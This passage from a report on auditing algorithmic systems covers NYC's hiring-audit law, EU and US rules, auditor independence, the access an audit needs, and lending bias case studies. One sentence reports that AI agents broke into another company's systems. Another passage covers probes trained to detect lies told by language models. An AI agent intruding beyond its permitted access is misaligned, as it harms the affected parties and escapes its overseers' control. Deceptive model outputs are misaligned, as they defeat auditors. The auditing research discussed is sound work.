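Suppose the tool selected 50% of group A and 90 of the 200 applicants known to belong to group B, or 45%. The reported impact ratio is 0.90. The race of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's selection rate would be 90 / 300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 100 belonged to group B and the tool selected them, the rate would be 63% and the ratio 1.27.

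By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. They could not find the job in question in 62%. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

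#### What the city missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the companies' bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly.

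One company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, and nobody has fully investigated them, so it would be wrong to conclude that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The result also can't be generalized to all employers, because the 32 companies came only from lists of employers that had published audits.

The complaints system worked badly too. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, but this didn't show that employers were complying, because calls were misdirected and applicants often didn't know that employers had used software to assess them.

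Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It promised to review audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations, research why complaints were so rare, or create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. The city cited limited resources and argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak because the city's own checks had missed most of the potential problems. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25* (2026).

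### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, many systems used in hiring, lending and welfare count as high-risk. Vendors of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight. Deployers must assign that oversight to competent people and monitor how the systems perform.

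The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these duties until December 2027 for high-risk systems in these areas, but laws against discrimination already apply. The permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias, described earlier, took effect in July 2026, so organisations can look for bias before the Act requires vendors to do so.

The Act does not specify which measure of bias to use or what result is acceptable. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, which should provide more detail. If the European Commission formally recognises the final version, vendors that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. The draft has no such effect, so an auditor can use its methods but should not present them as legal requirements.

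Some older systems have even longer to comply. The inspectorate's report on OxRec, written before the postponement, gave August 2030 as the date when most of the requirements would apply, because a public body was already using the system. The probation service had made no preparations, arguing that OxRec was not an AI system because it did not keep learning. The inspectors disagreed, since the Act's definition does not require continuous learning. They accepted that three other risk tools fell outside the Act because people had devised the scoring rules. As in New York, whether the organisation acted depended on its own view of whether the law covered its system.

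### State and federal rules in the US

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, and from using zip codes as proxies for protected groups. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for covered decisions, but Cunningham and Witt report that the state has postponed its detailed rules on how to do so.

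Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and does not require bias audits. Employers will have to tell people what the tool is for, what personal data it analyses and where the data comes from. Legislators dropped a requirement to explain the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, which would have been difficult to meet when nobody knows the decision factors. Employers cannot use the tool as a defence under the law, but a court may consider whether they tested it for bias. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, also make such testing relevant to discrimination claims and require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years.

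Federal agencies, by contrast, have retreated from disparate impact in both lending and employment. That retreat also weakens Local Law 144, which was supposed to work partly by exposing employers to federal enforcement. Employers can still face private and state claims, so they have a reason to hide bad results.

### Auditor independence and false assurance

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says credible audits require auditor independence, along with professionalism and trust in institutions. Local Law 144 requires auditors to have no financial interest in the employer or the result. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for more work next year. This problem is known in other fields, and *Null Compliance* cites research that found false data from both companies and outside auditors in air pollution monitoring.

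Critics call an audit "audit-washing" when it makes a system look trustworthy without properly testing it. The published New York audits include some likely examples. One audit used only test data and marked every result green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, but clients may not have published failed audits.

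Some defenders of audits accept this criticism but argue that better rules would solve much of the problem. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* says such rules need to establish who conducts the audit, what it covers, and why and how it is done. An audit that states its data, its method and what it left out is much harder to mistake for a general certificate of fairness.

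The New York record partly supports this reply. The audits were often poor, but outsiders could find the random scores and missing data because the law made employers publish the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register, keep old versions available and identify the exact version of the tool. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, so that employers could not choose lenient ones.

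An auditor's independence alone does not ensure that anyone acts on its findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit does not depend for business on the agencies it examines, and the minister responsible for digital government promised to address the faults it had found in the nine algorithms. But the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with the minister's intentions.

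## How much access an audit needs

Even an independent auditor can examine only what the organisation shows them or the law lets them demand. Companies are often reluctant to show much, because an auditor could leak trade secrets or personal data. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs.

### The dispute over black-box access

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit also needs access to the model's internals and to "outside-the-box" information, such as code, documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

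These positions are compatible, since black-box access could be necessary but not sufficient. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot show what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice or how they should fix a fault.

Cen and Alur's main premise is that an auditor can learn how a system behaves only from the finished model. Two teams can train models on the same data and get different results, because results also depend on the type of model, its settings and the random numbers it starts with. An auditor who sees only the data therefore can't tell how the system treats anyone. Casper and colleagues have no reason to dispute this, since they want auditors to have the model as well.

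Their own main premise is that queries reveal too little. Nobody can try every possible input, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss a rare failure. How serious this is depends on what the auditor is trying to show. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's hiring law requires selection rates, which an auditor can estimate by running a realistic sample of applicants through the tool. A rare failure would barely change those rates, but it would matter a lot to an auditor trying to show that the tool never penalises a particular disability. On this point, the two groups of researchers are mostly answering different questions.

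Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about whether to settle for the minimum access. Cen and Alur value black-box tests partly because the same test can be used on many systems, even after a vendor redesigns its model. They think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because nobody could tailor an audit to every system. Casper and colleagues worry that weak audits will lead people to trust systems that don't deserve it, and that today's limited access could become the permanent norm. New York's published audits partly support the worry about false trust, but their main faults were missing and unsuitable data, which access to the models' internals would not have fixed.

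In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) built 1,650 small models whose average outputs differed between two groups by varying amounts, then trained software to estimate each gap. When the software was reasonably large, giving it more queries cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Giving it access to the model's internals cut the error by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which queries measure directly.

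The result was different when the software had to check whether reported answers were genuine. With access only to the model's decisions, it did no better than guessing, however many queries it was allowed. It improved with more access to the model's internals. Black-box access therefore looks like enough to measure a gap if the auditor can trust the answers, but not to check whether they are genuine. However, the experiment was artificial, because the models had only five inputs and the software was trained on over 1,000 similar models whose gaps the researchers already knew.

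### What each kind of access can support

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% of those from group B. The table shows what an auditor might establish about this lender with each kind of access.

| Access | A claim it could support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Changing a northern postcode to a southern one turns 40 of 1,000 test refusals into approvals | How often postcodes decide real cases |
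| Decision records, with each applicant's group | The lender approved 60% of group A and 45% of group B last year | Which inputs caused the gap |
| Training data | The model learned from staff who approved group A more often than group B applicants with similar finances | Whether the model copied the staff |
| Documents | Managers knew about the gap before they released the model | Whether the gap still exists |
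| Model internals | The applicant's age never enters the calculation | Whether other inputs act as proxies for age |

Queries and decision records are much more useful together. The auditor could resubmit last year's applications with the same postcode on every one. If the system then approved 58% of group A and 54% of group B, the gap would have shrunk from 15 points to 4. That would be strong evidence that the system's use of postcodes caused most of the gap. The auditor could get this evidence without seeing inside the model.

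Neither source shows what the lender's staff knew or intended. Cen and Alur note that much of US law considers intent when assigning blame, so a lawyer might learn more from an email about postcodes than from another 10,000 queries.

### Secrecy, privacy and supervised access

Decision records and training data contain details of people's finances. Cen and Alur say the training method is probably a developer's most valuable commercial secret. Anyone who copied the model's internals could run the model themselves. Queries expose the least, but Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used them to recover training data.

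Casper and colleagues think companies can manage these risks without refusing access. A company could let auditors run analyses on its computers through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. It could also give them a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. For closer inspection, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are normal in financial auditing, would add legal protection. The interfaces are the least developed part of this plan, because some combinations of harmless-looking results could allow someone to reconstruct the model.

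Lending already has an example of supervised access. Upstart, a US financial technology company whose model assesses loan applicants, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor, under an agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation. The monitor would review what data Upstart held, consult the parties and then choose the tests itself. It would test for adverse impact and, if it found any, look for a less discriminatory model that predicted just as well. The CFPB also required Upstart to supply documentation, test its model periodically and give notice before making significant changes.

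Supervision can also be too tight. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Although they worked on site, they lacked even the black-box access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report.

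### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose an auditor submits 300 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and no decision changes. This does not prove that sex never matters. If it changes the decision in a share *π* of all such pairs, the chance of seeing no change in *n* independent tests is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *π* at which that chance falls to 5%:

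(1 − *π*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. For 300 tests, the bound is 0.99%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation 3/*n* for samples of more than 30. So 300 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 500 people at a lender with 50,000 applicants a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tests.

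The bound covers only cases like those in the sample. If every test applicant had a salaried job, it doesn't apply to self-employed people. The rule also works within a subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, but only with the subgroup's own numbers. If 30 of the 300 pairs described applicants over 60, the bound for that age group is about 10%. The tests must also be independent. Resubmitting ten applications under 30 pairs of names is closer to running ten tests than 300.

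Cen and Alur show that the burden of proof affects both how much evidence an audit needs and whether the audited company has a reason to provide it. Suppose a regulator tolerates a failure rate of up to 1% in a lender's decisions. If the regulator presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, the lender passes after ten clean tests and has a reason to supply as few cases as possible. If the regulator presumes noncompliance, the lender needs about 300 clean tests to pass, so it has a reason to cooperate. New York's rules refer to "statistically significant" audits but don't specify which presumption applies. Under a presumption of compliance, no amount of data can produce a statistically significant finding that a tool is unbiased.

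### Whether the tested system is the one people face

Even a very large test shows only how the tested version of a model behaves. In September 2022 Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, reported that it had found what would probably have been a workable, less discriminatory alternative to the company's model, but that Upstart had updated the model before the analysis was complete. The monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same methods to its current model and to later ones.

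Results can change even if the model does not. Suppose the lender in the table lowers the highest risk it will accept, and approvals fall from 60% to 40% in group A and from 45% to 24% in group B. The impact ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.60, although no applicant's score has changed. A deployer's standing instructions to a language model can have a similar effect. Staff may also use a score in ways the vendor did not expect, such as treating a warning as a refusal.

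*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a typical division in which the deployer holds the logs, the instructions in force and the settings, while the vendor holds the model and its training data. An auditor hired by the vendor may therefore never see what the deployer holds, and an outside regulator starts with access to neither side's information. Outsiders do have one advantage, because external researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026).

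A firm may also give an auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. This is too strong, and they list ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system as future work. A mismatch can also have innocent causes. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a study of Facebook in 2020 during which the algorithm changed without notice.

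Ordinary record-keeping deals with much of this. The auditor should record the model version, settings, instructions and cut-off for every test, and repeat the main tests after a significant change. The auditor can also draw 300 recent decisions at random from the lender's records and run their inputs through the test system. If all 300 results match, the test system and the live system probably disagree in no more than about 1% of cases like these. If some differ, the lender should be able to explain the differences by pointing to an update or a staff decision. Because the lender supplied the records, the auditor should check some of them against the letters applicants received.

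### Explanation tools and model internals

Explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. They are more systematic than asking a language model for its reasons, because the model's answer can leave out a factor that changed the result. Many tools alter the inputs and measure how the output changes, so they need only black-box access. But Casper and colleagues warn that such tools often fail to identify causes, and that people can exploit them to make harmful decisions look reasonable.

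Past decisions alone may not show which of two correlated inputs affected the outcome. Suppose everyone with a northern postcode applied through the lender's northern branch. A tool that learns from past decisions could attribute them to the postcode or the branch, because either would explain them equally well. The auditor can separate the two by submitting applications that combine a northern postcode with a southern branch. In such cases, the tool's output can suggest what to test, but the audit report should not present it as a finding.

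Internal access lets the auditor use better tools, such as a probe, a small model trained to predict an applicant's ethnicity from the lending model's internal calculations. If a good probe fails, the lending model is probably not using information about ethnicity, and this is stronger evidence than a set of queries that reveal no bias. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about whether a chatbot adapts its answers to users' politics. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the lending model but may not affect its decisions.

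A probe may also work only in the setting where researchers trained it. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four language models and measured how often a probe ranked a lie above an honest answer, where guessing would score 0.5. With full access and the most data, the average was 0.99 for the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 for other kinds. More access sometimes worsened the results on new kinds of lies. A probe for one form of bias could miss another in the same way.

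An auditor who can see the internals of a simple scoring formula can determine which inputs count and by how much. In 2024, Casper and colleagues described thorough analysis of a large model as an open challenge. Even from a complete account of the calculation, the auditor could not tell whether the lender had a good enough reason for using postcodes.

### Disparity, cause and remedy

The access an auditor needs also depends on whether the task is to detect a disparity, explain it or choose a remedy. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusually good access to a US online lending platform, with repayment records for 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 and every input to the platform's risk model. The platform withheld the risk score itself. Race was estimated from names and addresses, and sex from names.

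The researchers looked for disparities by comparing the annual return on loans to each group, which should be similar if a lender prices risk accurately. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore seemed to be getting cheaper loans than their risk justified. The platform had not planned this, since its target returns for both groups were among the highest. The gaps remained when the researchers simulated every approved applicant taking the first offer.

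To look for the cause without the score, the researchers trained their own model on the platform's inputs. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's. Among borrowers whom the platform had charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model had the same fault. The withheld score could have confirmed this, but it would not have explained why the inputs were misleading for these groups, which the researchers could not establish.

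Adding race and sex to the inputs corrected the estimates. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while women's approval rate would have risen by 1.5 points. US lending law prohibits this remedy, however much access an auditor has. The study's finding also depends on its measure, which concerns the price of loans. A lender that refused some Black applicants at random could still earn equal returns on the loans it made.

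Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, found no disparities in pricing, according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). It also found no quantitative evidence that any input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, according to its final report. But it did find a significant gap in approvals between Black and non-Hispanic White applicants. The monitor had explained in an earlier report that the gap did not prove a violation, because it had not adjusted for creditworthiness. Under its method, the gap was a reason to search for a less discriminatory model.

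That search led to a dispute that more access could not resolve. Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, according to Protect Borrowers, but it rejected the alternative model. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* reports that Upstart thought the change would make its model less accurate. The monitor objected to requiring an alternative to perform exactly as well as the current model, regardless of uncertainty in the measurements. For example, if the current model ranks borrowers correctly 70.0% of the time and the alternative 69.8%, with a margin of error of half a point, these measurements cannot show which is better. Someone still has to decide whether the lender may keep the current model, which has the larger gap in approvals.

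Lenders' own staff may have all the access they want and still apply a weak standard. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, found that testing for discrimination was common but that methods varied widely. One participant's institution considered a model low risk if its predicted default rate for each group matched that group's past rate. A model could pass this test, as it could a calibration test, by giving everyone in a group the same score.
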